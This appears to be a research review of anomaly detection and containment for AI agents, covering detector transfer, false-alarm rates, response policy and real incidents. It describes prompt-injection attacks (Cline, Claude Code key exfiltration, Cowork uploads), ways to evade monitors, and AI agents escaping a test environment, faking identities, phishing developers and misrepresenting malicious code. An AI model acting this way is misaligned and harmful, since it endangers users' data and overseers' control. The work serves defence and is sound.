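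They then trained several detectors on AgentDrift, the synthetic traces from Pinjari and Saint-Germain. New tasks made almost no difference. This fits with Zavrak's result, because tasks within one area of AgentDrift, such as banking, share the same tools, so a new task gives the detector no unfamiliar tool names.

New tools made a detector that relied on tool names much less accurate. The detector used the sequence of tool names along with general features, such as the number of calls and the length of responses, and had an AUROC of 0.936. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names during the test, the AUROC fell to 0.674 and the false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. A simpler detector that used only the general features stayed at 0.830. Hiding some tool names at random during training kept the false positive rate between 5% and 7%, although the AUROC still fell to 0.794.

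The most influential of the general features was the average length of tool responses, which an attacker can change by writing a longer injection. Adding 1,200 characters to each injection cut one detector's recall from 77.1% to 3.3%. Abbasi and colleagues measured only the effect on the detector, so they don't know whether agents would still have followed the longer injections.

On AgentDojo, every detector trained on AgentDrift did about as well as guessing, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52. The same designs reached AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so the attacks were detectable. One of the designs was a reimplementation of DriftNet. On new AgentDrift tasks, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.973, close to the 0.983 that *DriftNet* reports. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.481.

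The main suspected cause is the wording of the benchmarks. In AgentDrift, the text "2026" appears in 74% of the benign training traces but in fewer than 5% of the attacked ones, because the generator used different templates for each. In AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases appear in 99.6% of the compromised traces and in none of the benign ones. A detector can score almost perfectly on either benchmark by learning such patterns, but they don't help it detect attacks elsewhere. The two benchmarks also differ in their tools and in how they define a compromise, so the experiment can't isolate one cause.

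One monitor, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did work on both benchmarks. It uses a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. It was not trained on either benchmark, yet its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. With Claude, it flagged 88.3% of the compromised sessions and 3.8% of the benign ones. Meta had used AgentDojo to evaluate the prompt, so these results may slightly overstate its performance. On AgentDrift, the same setup flagged 31.3% of the sessions without an attack, many of which were designed to resemble attacks.

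AlignmentCheck compares an agent's actions with the request instead of with past behaviour, so it needs no history and can still work when the agent uses a new tool. But it would probably miss the altered invoice, because the company asked the agent to pay its suppliers and a payment in a supplier's name appears to do that. The monitor receives neither the email's text nor the supplier's earlier account number.

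### Which results survive a change

The table collects the changes that researchers have tested.

| Change | Detector | Before the change | After it | Does the result survive? |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| New tasks, often with different tools | Zavrak's network, metadata | AUROC 0.898 | 0.640 | No |
| New tasks, often with different tools | Zavrak's network, content | AUROC 0.992 | 0.891 | Mostly |
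| New tasks, same tools | Abbasi and colleagues' sequence detector | AUROC 0.936 | 0.916 | Yes |
| All tool names unfamiliar | Abbasi and colleagues' sequence detector | AUROC 0.936 | 0.674 | No |
| New model behind the agent | Sanna's classifiers | Accuracy 92.7% | 49.2% | Only after training on every model |
| Attack changes arguments only, instead of arguments and responses | Zavrak's network, content | Recall 86.9% | 36.8% | No |
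| Attacks absent from training | Skynet, from Zhang and colleagues | No comparison | Recall 82.7% | Unclear, because the normal sessions came from other datasets |
| New benchmark | Reimplementation of DriftNet | AUROC 0.998 | 0.481 | No |
| New benchmark | AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3, trained on neither | AUROC 0.856 | 0.930 | Yes |

None of these studies trained a detector at one organisation and tested it at another. Two companies' invoice agents could differ in their model, tools and the wording of their suppliers' emails all at once, much as the two benchmarks do. A vendor's results from other customers are therefore weak evidence of how its detector would perform on a new customer's agent, unless the vendor can show that earlier results carried over to new customers.

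## False alarms, investigation and automatic response

The fourth premise is that alarms come early enough, and are rare enough, to act on. Even a detector that transfers well to a new company is of little use there if nearly all its alarms are false. Benchmarks are a poor guide to how rare alarms will be in practice because they contain so many attacks. In RAS-Eval, 86% of sessions contained an attack, while a company's own agents probably spend almost all their time on harmless work.

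### Precision when attacks are rare

Suppose attackers compromise a share *b* of an agent's sessions, and a monitor has recall *r* and false positive rate *f*. Of *N* sessions, *bN* contain an attack, and the monitor flags *rbN* of these. The other (1 − *b*)*N* are benign, and it flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of them. Precision is the true alarms divided by all alarms, and *N* cancels out:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

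The table applies this to the best classifier in Zavrak's test, which had a recall of 92.7% and a false positive rate of 7.1%. Setting precision to one half gives the last column, *f* = *rb*/(1 − *b*).

| Share of sessions with an attack | True alarms per 10,000 sessions | False alarms per 10,000 sessions | Precision | False positive rate at which half of alarms are real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
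| 1 in 100 | 93 | 703 | 12% | 0.94% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 709 | 1.3% | 0.093% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 | 710 | 0.13% | 0.0093% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, because almost every session is benign in all three. Precision falls because there are fewer attacks to find. If one session in 10,000 contains an attack, the monitor raises about 710 false alarms and at most one true alarm over those 10,000 sessions. For half its alarms to be real, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, less than a seven-hundredth of its original value.

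A precision of 0.13% may be tolerable for a single agent. The invoice agent makes about 10,000 payments a year, so its owner would get about three false alarms per working day. If an accountant earning $50 an hour spends five minutes on each, they cost about $3,000 a year. Catching 92.7% of altered invoices would justify that expense if one $4,000 invoice were altered each year. This assumes that the accountant still checks alarms carefully after hundreds of false ones.

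### From audit records to agents

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this argument to computer security. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare its target is. Axelsson imagined a site with a couple of dozen users whose computers write a million audit records a day. The site has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 2 in every 100,000 records are part of an intrusion.

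With perfect recall and one false alarm per 100,000 benign records, precision would be about two thirds, meaning that about two in three alarms would be real. Lowering recall to 70% reduces precision only to 58%. But if the false positive rate rises to one in 1,000, precision is about 2% even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit what a detector can do more than missed attacks do. He doubted that even detectors based on fixed policies could achieve a false positive rate of one in 100,000 while catching half the intrusions.

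These figures don't transfer directly to agents. Axelsson's detector classified records, while most detectors for agents classify sessions or tool calls. There are far fewer of these, so the same false positive rate produces fewer alarms. The attack rates are guesses in both cases, and Axelsson called his own probabilities subjective. He considered a possible exception for anomaly detection that looks for a stolen identity, since it may be able to observe the intruder for a long time before classifying the behaviour. That would not help with the altered invoice, because that attack is over after three tool calls.

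Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson raised a different problem in a 2010 paper on machine learning for intrusion detection. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) summarises it as a closed-world assumption, in which developers train a model as if the benchmark data covered every input it will receive, although real network traffic is much more varied. Abbasi and colleagues found a similar problem with agents, where detectors trained on one benchmark did no better than guessing on another. The two problems reinforce each other because unfamiliar but harmless work raises the false positive rate, and precision is most sensitive to that rate.

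Recent reviews suggest that researchers in network intrusion detection have not solved either problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of AI tools for sorting alarms, concludes that "algorithmic progress has outpaced operational validation". Spanos and Kantzavelou (2026), in *Evaluating ML-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, call the near-perfect results in their field an illusion. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) lists nine gaps in how researchers test these systems, including the effect of attackers who adapt and the delay between an event and its alarm. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026) reports that written rules still dominate detection on individual machines in practice, although most research in that area has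 been on anomaly detection and machine learning.

### What false alarms do to attention

Axelsson believed that low precision would lead a security officer to ignore all alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate. He noted that burglars were known to prefer getting past alarm systems during the day, when guards are used to false alarms.

An experiment with the coding agent Claude Code gives some support for this. The agent can ask its user to approve each command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid professional testers used the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more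 requests.

Testers had less to lose than people working on their own code, so the 13.6% may understate the rate in real work. Tiredness could also account for part of the decline. Anthropic also sells the automatic check it compared the testers with, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the result is a warning for the invoice agent's owner, who may be relying on a clerk to approve each payment. At 40 payments a day, the clerk approves 200 in a working week, probably all of them harmless.

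People seem to look more carefully at some requests than at others. Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests to run a single command but 39% of the plans it presents for approval, though this may be because plans contain more to disagree with. The difference is consistent with asking the clerk only about payments to new accounts, which are rare and give the clerk something specific to check.

### Ways to reduce false alarms

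Operators can combine several signals before raising an alarm. Under the figures above, one signal multiplies the odds of an attack by 92.7/7.1, or about 13. If attacks occur in one session in 10,000, the odds start at 1 to 9,999. Four independent signals of that strength would multiply them by about 29,000, so most sessions that triggered all four would be real attacks. But requiring all four would lower recall to 74%, and four independent signals would be hard to find. For example, a new bank account, an email announcing it and a call to the supplier-update page occur together whenever a supplier honestly changes banks.

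Ranking alarms does not reduce their number, but it helps staff focus on the most important ones. The invoice agent's owner could rank them by the amount of money at risk. An attacker who knew this could keep the amounts small, and an altered invoice for $4,000 might never reach the top of the list.

A second-stage check examines only the sessions the first stage flagged, and the system raises an alarm only if both stages flag a session. Suppose the first monitor has the recall and false positive rate above, and the second, used alone, has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. If their errors are independent, adding the second monitor lowers recall to 83.4% (0.927 × 0.90) and the false positive rate to 0.355% (0.071 × 0.05). If one session in 100 contains an attack, precision rises from 12% to 70%. If one in 10,000 does, precision rises from 0.13% to 2.3%, and false alarms fall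 from 710 to about 36 per 10,000 sessions.

Independence here means that a benign session wrongly flagged by the first monitor is no more likely than any other benign session to be wrongly flagged by the second. Monitors often lack this independence. For example, a statistical baseline can flag an honest change of bank details because the account is new, and a language model can flag it because the email asks for payment to a different account. If one session in 100 were an attack and the second check wrongly confirmed half the benign sessions it received, instead of 5%, precision would be 19%. Phoning the supplier is a better second check because it uses evidence that neither monitor has and that the attacker probably does not control.

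Two checks can also miss the same attacks. In the approval experiment, the automatic check let through 116 dangerous commands. The testers rejected only six of these (5%), though they rejected 13.6% of all commands. Adding a human reviewer to the automatic check would therefore have raised recall by less than one percentage point.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives results for a working two-stage check. Before a risky command runs, a language model makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the command, the model examines the same material again with step-by-step reasoning. The second stage cut the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls, but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the full check could be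 from about 8% to 30%. The miss rate for attacks may also differ, because these cases involved overeager behaviour.

Both stages use the same input, so they can miss the same things. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes as consent for the agent to overwrite the project's history.

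If the monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of the calls it checks, an agent that makes 50 checked calls has an 18% chance of at least one wrong block. The invoice agent makes only one risky call per session, the payment, and the monitor would wrongly stop about 40 payments a year.

The operator can also limit what the agent can do, so that fewer actions need checking. InfoQ (2026) reports that approval requests in Claude Code fell by 84% after Anthropic added a sandbox that lets the agent write within its workspace but blocks network access by default. Similarly, if an invoice agent can pay only approved accounts, the operator needs no alarm for payments to unfamiliar ones.

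### Dwell time and coverage

Dwell time is the time between an anomaly and a person noticing it. Coverage is the share of alarms that someone investigates. According to Pomerium, Anthropic's zero-trust guide recommends measuring both early because they are the measures automation can improve most.

High recall is less useful when coverage is low. Suppose a company runs ten invoice agents, which together raise about 28 false alarms a day, and an analyst has time to investigate 14, so coverage is about 50%. If the analyst picks alarms at random, the company investigates only 46% of attacks (0.927 × 0.50), although its monitor detects 92.7%. Lowering the alarm threshold could make this worse by adding false alarms faster than true ones.

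Dwell time includes both the delay before the alarm and the wait for someone to read it. If a session ends at 4 p.m., the monitor reviews it ten minutes later, and the accountant reads alarms at 9 the next morning, dwell time is about 17 hours, nearly all of it spent waiting for the accountant. A faster detector would barely shorten that, so the company would do better to send alarms about payments to someone's phone.

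A language model can do the first investigation of every alarm. Anthropic (2026) describes using Claude this way on its own security team. Claude looks up related messages, documents and code, labels each alarm as harmless or malicious, and adds a confidence score. False alarms fell from about a third to 7%, and the team can now examine weak signals it previously had no time for. Investigations that used to take hours of manual work now take three or four minutes.

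These percentages are shares of alarms, so they are not comparable with the 7.1% in the calculation above. Precision was about two thirds before the change, which suggests that the alarms were already well filtered. The team is still working out how often the model misses something an analyst would have caught, so the fall in false alarms could have come with some loss of recall. Anthropic suggests starting with a small trial. A company would give the model one noisy alarm rule and read-only access to the data, compare its decisions with a human reviewer's for two weeks, and extend it to another rule only if the model and the reviewer agree often enough.

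### Blocking a payment or reporting it afterwards

Checking a payment before it is made can prevent the loss from an altered payment, but every false alarm interrupts legitimate work. Reviewing sessions after they finish avoids that interruption, so false alarms take up only staff time, but it is too late to stop the payment.

Claude Code reduces the disruption from mistaken blocks by letting the agent continue after a block. The agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software brings in a person, or ends the session if nobody is available. These limits also restrict how many attempts an attacker who has hijacked the agent can make.

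If the check wrongly stops the invoice agent's payment to a supplier's new account, the agent has no safer account to pay instead, so the payment has to wait for a person. Claude Code's check would probably miss the altered invoice anyway. Like AlignmentCheck, it would not receive the supplier's email, because it leaves out the results of tool calls to keep hostile text from influencing its decision. A separate probe scans incoming text for injected instructions, but it only adds a warning for the agent, and the attacker's email may look like an ordinary request.

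### Who should stop the agent

When an alarm arrives, the company can hold one payment, freeze one supplier's details, revoke the agent's bank credentials or shut the agent down. Software can do any of these immediately, while a person may take hours. Whether to let it depends on how often the alarm is real and what a mistake costs. If *p* is precision, *L* is the loss a response would prevent and *C* is the cost of responding to a false alarm, an automatic response pays off on average when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. That is the same as:

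*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose the altered invoice is for $4,000. Holding the payment while someone phones the supplier costs $20, so it pays off if precision is above 0.5%. Shutting the agent down for a day delays 40 payments and costs, say, $1,000 in late fees and staff time, so precision has to be above 20%. With attacks in one session in 10,000, the single monitor's precision of 0.13% is too low for either response, while the two-stage check's 2.3% is high enough to justify holding the payment. If the attacker could keep going and a shutdown would save ten payments instead of one, the threshold for shutting down drops from 20% to 2.4%.

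The $1,000 could be an underestimate, because a supplier who is paid late may stop deliveries. An attacker could also trigger alarms on purpose to keep the agent from working. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma: acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes rules based on how long to wait before responding.

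Anthropic's advice on whether people or software should decide to contain an agent is not entirely consistent. Pomerium quotes Anthropic's guide as telling companies to "automate the bookkeeping around incidents, not the decisions". Software would collect evidence and write notes, and people would decide whether to contain the agent. But the guide's Enterprise tier includes automatic containment, and Resilient Cyber gives ending sessions and revoking credentials as examples. People could reconcile the two by deciding in advance which responses software may carry out alone. Holding a payment is a good candidate because it does little harm and is easy to undo. A person could still decide whether to shut the agent down.

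That person has to be available and have the authority to act. Anthropic recommends deciding in advance who may take a service offline or replace a credential, and how quickly, and practising for five incidents in the same week. Clinton recommends preparing three kinds of off switch: one that disconnects every agent from its tools, one that removes access for one group of users, and one that disables only the actions that change data in one system. Clinton also cites a 2026 report by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident caused by an insider. An agent that makes 40 payments a day would make about 1,900 in that time.

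### Removing permissions instead of watching

Some security engineers argue that a company gains more by limiting what an agent can do than by watching what it does. Anthropic has put most of its engineering effort in this area into containment, because any defence based on probabilities will miss some attacks. Clinton says a company that fears its agent will delete a production database can remove the delete action from the agent's tools, so that no monitor has to catch it. He calls a list of approved destinations for outgoing traffic the strongest control against prompt injection, since an agent that follows a hostile instruction still has nowhere to send stolen data.

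Limits on permissions also hold when an agent's behaviour changes for harmless reasons. Anthropic has an agent that helps respond to incidents by reading logs, posting messages and drafting reports. In November 2025, the company gave it a newer model and changed nothing else. The agent found the cause of a fault while the on-call engineer was still absent and, for the first time, asked another agent to write a fix. An anomaly detector might well have raised an alarm. No harm followed, because neither agent could change the live system without a person's review.

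However, an attacker can misuse the permissions an agent needs to do its job. Anthropic acknowledges that access controls will not prevent this. Resilient Cyber describes an agent that can read a customer database and send emails. Both permissions are reasonable, but a prompt injection could make the agent email customer records to an outsider. According to wal.sh's *How We Contain Claude* (2026), the two most serious incidents in Anthropic's account of its containment work both involved data leaving through a permitted route.

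Containment can also make monitoring harder. Forkast reports that security software on the host machine often cannot monitor activity inside an agent's sandbox, and that corporate compliance teams have complained about this. A company that adds a sandbox may need to collect records from inside it to keep evidence of the actions the sandbox still permits.

Restricting payments to a register of approved accounts would stop the altered invoice, but the invoice agent must keep its permission to pay real suppliers. The company would still have to check payments against its orders and past invoices to catch duplicate or inflated bills from those suppliers.

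## Real compromises and how they were discovered

When a company cannot remove a permission, a person or a monitoring system has to notice its misuse. The case for anomaly detection starts from the premise that a compromised agent behaves differently. So far, the evidence on this premise has come from attacks that researchers built for their tests. Incident reports from 2025 and 2026 describe what attackers did with real agents and credentials, and sometimes who noticed and how.

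Most of these reports mention no behavioural baseline for the agent concerned. In those cases, any verdict on whether a baseline would have raised an alarm is a hypothetical judgement based on the published timeline.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Cloudflare, which runs network services, used it to let visitors contact the company. Drift connected to the Salesforce account where Cloudflare keeps its support records. It did this with an OAuth token, a credential that lets one program use another without a password.

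In 2025, attackers stole tokens like this one from Drift's maker, Salesloft. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, they had access to the company's account on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, between March and June. They then took customers' tokens from Drift's cloud servers. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, date the thefts of customer data from 8 August to at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

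Cloudflare (2025) reconstructed what the attacker did with its token almost to the second.

| Time (UTC) | What the attacker did |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | Logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account and listed every type of record in it |
| 13 August, 19:33 | Logged in again and ran a broad query on support cases, which returned a large amount of data |
| 14 August | Counted accounts, contacts and users, studied how support staff handle cases, and looked up the limits on requests |
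| 16 August, 19:28 | Counted the support cases |
| 17 August, 11:11 | Logged in from a new address and exported the text of the support cases in just over three minutes |
| 17 August, 11:15 | Deleted the export job to hide the theft |

Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft told it about unusual activity linked to Drift. That was more than ten days after the first login and about six days after the export. The stolen text contained 104 of Cloudflare's own API tokens. The company replaced them all and found no suspicious activity involving them.

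A baseline of the Drift integration's normal Salesforce use would plausibly have flagged this. A website chatbot has little reason to list every type of record, count the company's users or export all its support cases. An alarm at the first login would have given Cloudflare about 21 hours' warning before the first large query and four and a half days' warning before the export. However, both of the attacker's IP addresses belonged to ordinary cloud providers, so an alarm based on the address alone might also have gone off whenever Salesloft moved a server.

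The baseline would have had to cover how the credential was used rather than how the chatbot behaved. The attacker did not need to instruct the chatbot, and none of the reports describes any change in its conversations. A monitor that read only the chatbot's traces would probably have found nothing, because the evidence was in Salesforce's logs. The attacker deleted the export job, but those logs survived, so Cloudflare could reconstruct the theft. For the invoice agent, the equivalent is to monitor what happens at the bank under the agent's credentials, as well as what the agent does.

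### Alerts at two Darktrace customers

At least two companies had a monitor that did react to the stolen tokens. *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026) describes alerts from Darktrace, whose security software learns how each organisation normally uses its cloud services. On 17 August, an account at one customer logged in through Drift from a rare IP address while its user was active somewhere else. The attacker exported Cloudflare's data from the same address that day. A burst of requests to Salesforce followed the login, including one that probably started a bulk export and one that deleted a job.

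The next day, the same sequence occurred at a second customer, all within a minute of the login. Darktrace's software suggested disabling the account, but the customer's settings required a person to confirm.

The alerts are good evidence that a baseline can flag a credential stolen from an agent's maker, because they preceded 20 August, when Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens. They are weaker evidence that alerting helped, because Foulger does not report whether anyone at either alerted company read the alerts in time or acted on them. Darktrace also sells the method, and it published the account after the attack was public knowledge. Recall cannot be estimated, because Foulger does not say how many of Darktrace's other customers had data stolen without an alert. The account also gives no false positive rate.

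A person could hardly have confirmed anything within a minute. Even an automatic block might have come too late, because the suggestion relied partly on the deletion request, which the attacker sent last. To prevent the export, the software would have had to disable the account based on the login alone, which is a weaker signal and would cause more false alarms.

For a chatbot, that could still be worthwhile. Suppose that cutting Drift off from Salesforce by mistake costs $100 in delayed enquiries, and a theft of support records costs $100,000. By the earlier rule for automatic responses, the block pays off if precision is above 100/(100 + 100,000), or about 0.1%. Most companies can manage for an hour without their chatbot having access to customer records, so they can tolerate many mistaken blocks.

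### The rogue Cline release

In the Cline case, an attacker could take control of the agent itself. Cline makes a coding agent, and in December 2025 it set up a separate agent, running on Claude, to sort the issues people report on its GitHub page. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that anyone could open an issue and that the agent could run shell commands. An attacker could therefore put an instruction in an issue's title and have the agent carry it out.

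The sorting agent had no permission to publish software or change Cline's code. But it shared a store of temporary files with the job that builds new releases each night, which had access to the publishing keys. An attacker could plant files in that store to run code in the release job and steal the keys. The agent's own permissions therefore understated how severe a compromise could be, just as the search agent's did when it could pass notes to the invoice agent.

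Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found the flaw and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act on the report until Khan published the flaw on 9 February. It then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys, but it deleted the wrong key for npm, the registry from which developers install Cline. On 17 February, someone used the key that should have been deleted to publish a false release of Cline. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the attack to a single GitHub issue whose title contained a prompt injection.

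The false release added one command, which installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on the user's machine. The release stayed up for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. Cline calls the practical harm low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the attacker took no user data, but the same method could have delivered something much more harmful.

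The first known warning came from a person who examined how Cline had set up the agent, not from an alarm. It arrived 47 days before the false release, which was early enough to act, but the company did nothing about it for the first 39 days. A detector would have helped little if the company had left its alarms unread for as long. Cline does not say who first noticed the false release.

A baseline that included the sorting agent's commands would plausibly have flagged the attack. An ordinary session presumably consists of reading an issue, looking through the code and posting a reply, whereas an attacker had to fill the shared store with more than 10 gigabytes of data to push out the legitimate files before planting others. The post-mortem does not include the agent's trace, so this judgement assumes that the attacker followed the route Cline describes.

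A fixed rule would have been enough to catch the false release, because every legitimate version corresponds to a run of Cline's release job and this one did not. Cline later checked its other releases since December this way, and it now publishes each version with a cryptographic record of the run that produced it. A scanner that checked only the main program would have passed the false release, because that file was unchanged from the previous version.

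### The break-in at Hugging Face

Anomaly detection gave the first sign of an attack at Hugging Face in July 2026. The company's detection system collects signals from its servers, and a language model separates real threats from routine activity. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the system connected several signals and flagged the intrusion. The intruder had used a malicious dataset to run code on a server that processes datasets, then collected credentials and spread to other parts of the network over a weekend.

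The intruder was an AI agent. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agent escaped from its test environment while OpenAI was testing its ability to exploit software flaws. Hugging Face believes the agent was looking for the test's solutions. The only customer content it read was five datasets that appear to relate to the test.

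This is the clearest case of an anomaly alarm revealing a real attack, but the monitor covered servers, and nobody had compromised an agent that Hugging Face was running. A server that processes datasets also has a narrower range of normal behaviour than most agents do, and its work rarely requires collecting cloud credentials or exploring the internal network. A baseline might not work as well for an agent that reads emails and decides what to do about them.

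The alarm did not bring a quick response either. Miggo, which sells security software, reports that the system ranked the alert too low to page the staff on call. Hugging Face's own disclosure is consistent with this, because one of the company's fixes was to ensure that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. The agent averaged about 160 actions an hour over the four and a half days, so even a short delay let it take many more.

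Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial language models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days. It advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it.

### Anthropic's phishing test

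The next three cases are demonstrations in which researchers attacked an agent to see what it would do. They had no reported victims, but the researchers knew exactly what the agent had read and done.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code, as a colleague might. Most of the prompt was routine setup instructions, but one step told Claude to read the file holding the user's AWS keys, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. In 25 reruns, Claude sent the keys 24 times.

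That figure measures how reliably a single prompt works after someone has pasted it in. It is not a phishing success rate, since the exercise as described involved one employee, and it is weak evidence of how Claude would respond to other wording.

The attack worked because Anthropic's defences in the model depend partly on whether the user wants an action, and here the user had typed the instruction. Anthropic concludes that there was therefore "nothing anomalous for a classifier to catch". AlignmentCheck, which looks for goals that the user did not set, would probably have failed too, because the user appeared to have set this one.

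The session might still have looked unusual against a baseline of the employee's past sessions. A baseline of tool names alone would probably have shown nothing, because coding agents routinely read files and make network requests. One that also included the files opened and addresses contacted might well have raised an alarm, if the employee's agent had never before read the key file and then contacted an unfamiliar server. A rule like the one in Project Quarry, which flags an outside request soon after an agent reads secrets, could also have caught the session. Nobody has reported testing either method on this prompt. Both would also flag some legitimate work, since developers sometimes ask agents to deploy software with those keys.

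An alarm just after the event would be more useful here than in the invoice case. The company could cancel the stolen keys within minutes, possibly before the attacker used them, but it can't cancel a payment that has left the bank. Even so, the only defences Anthropic trusts against this type of attack are limits on the environment, such as keeping the key file out of the agent's reach.

After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt in the company's Slack, its internal chat service, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read Slack. The company then added a canary to the thread, a unique string of text that would reveal whether an agent had picked up the prompt. A canary needs no baseline and should cause almost no false alarms, because the string has no reason to appear anywhere else. But it can only detect misuse of text that already contains one.

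### Ordinary actions with one detail changed

An outside researcher showed Anthropic an attack that closely resembles the altered invoice. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs in a sealed environment that lets traffic out only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the agent needs to work. The attack used a file containing hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the user's folder and uploaded them to Anthropic's service with the attacker's key. The filter let the files through because their destination was on the approved list.

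A baseline of destinations would not have helped, because the agent contacts that address in every session. The only suspicious detail was the key, which determined whose account received the files. If the monitor recorded each request's key, a baseline could have shown that this one was new. Anthropic chose a rule instead, and the environment now allows only requests that carry the session's own credential.

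Anthropic concludes more broadly that once an agent has obeyed a poisoned tool result, the log contains only a successful, authorised request, so "there's no after-the-fact signal to find." That is too strong as a general rule, because an investigator with a record of the keys could have found the upload. But it is true of logs that record only the type of request and its destination, which is all that many operators keep.

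The Next Web's *Researchers tricked an OpenClaw AI agent into leaking AWS keys* describes a similar demonstration by Varonis. Varonis researchers gave an email agent an inbox full of realistic but fake company data. When a message claimed to come from a team leader with an urgent technical problem, the agent searched the inbox for credentials and forwarded them. It also sent customer records when another message requested them for a presentation.

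An email agent's job is to find information and send it to colleagues, so the order and number of its actions would probably match its baseline. The sender's address would be new, but honest colleagues sometimes write from personal accounts, so a new address is as hard to judge as a supplier's change of bank.

### Harmful conduct with no outside attacker

In July 2026, AI agents that had not been compromised acted against real people and organisations during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had given several models a hacking challenge in a simulated network. It had deliberately left them access to the internet and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that agents had taken such actions in 10 of 122 runs. It counted 19 actions, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them.

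In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities, and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* adds that after a GitHub user publicly identified the malware, the agent rewrote the code's history and called the malicious part an accident. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

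The conduct began on 25 July. AISI first noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic: data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The alarm came three days late and partly by luck. The agent was using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions and might not have used it without them, and the false identities had set off no alarm by themselves. AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

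The alarm is also ambiguous evidence for learned baselines of normal behaviour, because AISI calls the traffic anomalous but does not describe the detector. A fixed rule that flags Tor traffic would have raised the same alarm without such a baseline.

A baseline of actions would have been difficult to build anyway, because these agents had been told to hack and hostile commands were part of their normal work. The important difference was whom they targeted, so a list of permitted targets would have distinguished acceptable attacks from unacceptable ones more clearly. AISI is now adding finer controls on network access, along with monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run.

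One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, and agents in later runs found and used them. A monitor that examined each run alone could have missed the connection, as with the search agent and the invoice agent.

### Which sign came first

The table compares the first known sign in each case where an agent or attacker reached real targets.

| Case | Did an outsider compromise an agent or its credentials? | First known sign | Delay |
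|---|---|---|---|
| Drift token at Cloudflare | Yes | Notice from Salesforce and Salesloft | More than ten days after the first login |
| Drift tokens at two Darktrace customers | Yes | Anomaly alerts on the accounts | Apparently the same day, with no reported response |
| Cline | Yes | A researcher's report of the flaw | 11 days after the flaw appeared |
| Hugging Face | No, an agent broke into servers | Anomaly alarm on the servers | Probably about four days until the response |
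| AISI | No | Alarm about Tor traffic | Three days |

In these cases, no alarm about a deployed agent's own behaviour was the first sign that an outsider had compromised it. The Darktrace alerts come closest, because they concerned credentials belonging to an agent's connection and preceded the public warning. Hugging Face's alarm is the better example of detection leading to a response, but in that case the agent was the intruder.

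This is only weak evidence against agent monitoring. About half the organisations in Abnormal AI's survey maintain no baseline for agents, so some of these cases may have had no monitor in place to raise the first alarm. Five cases are also far too few to estimate a detection rate.

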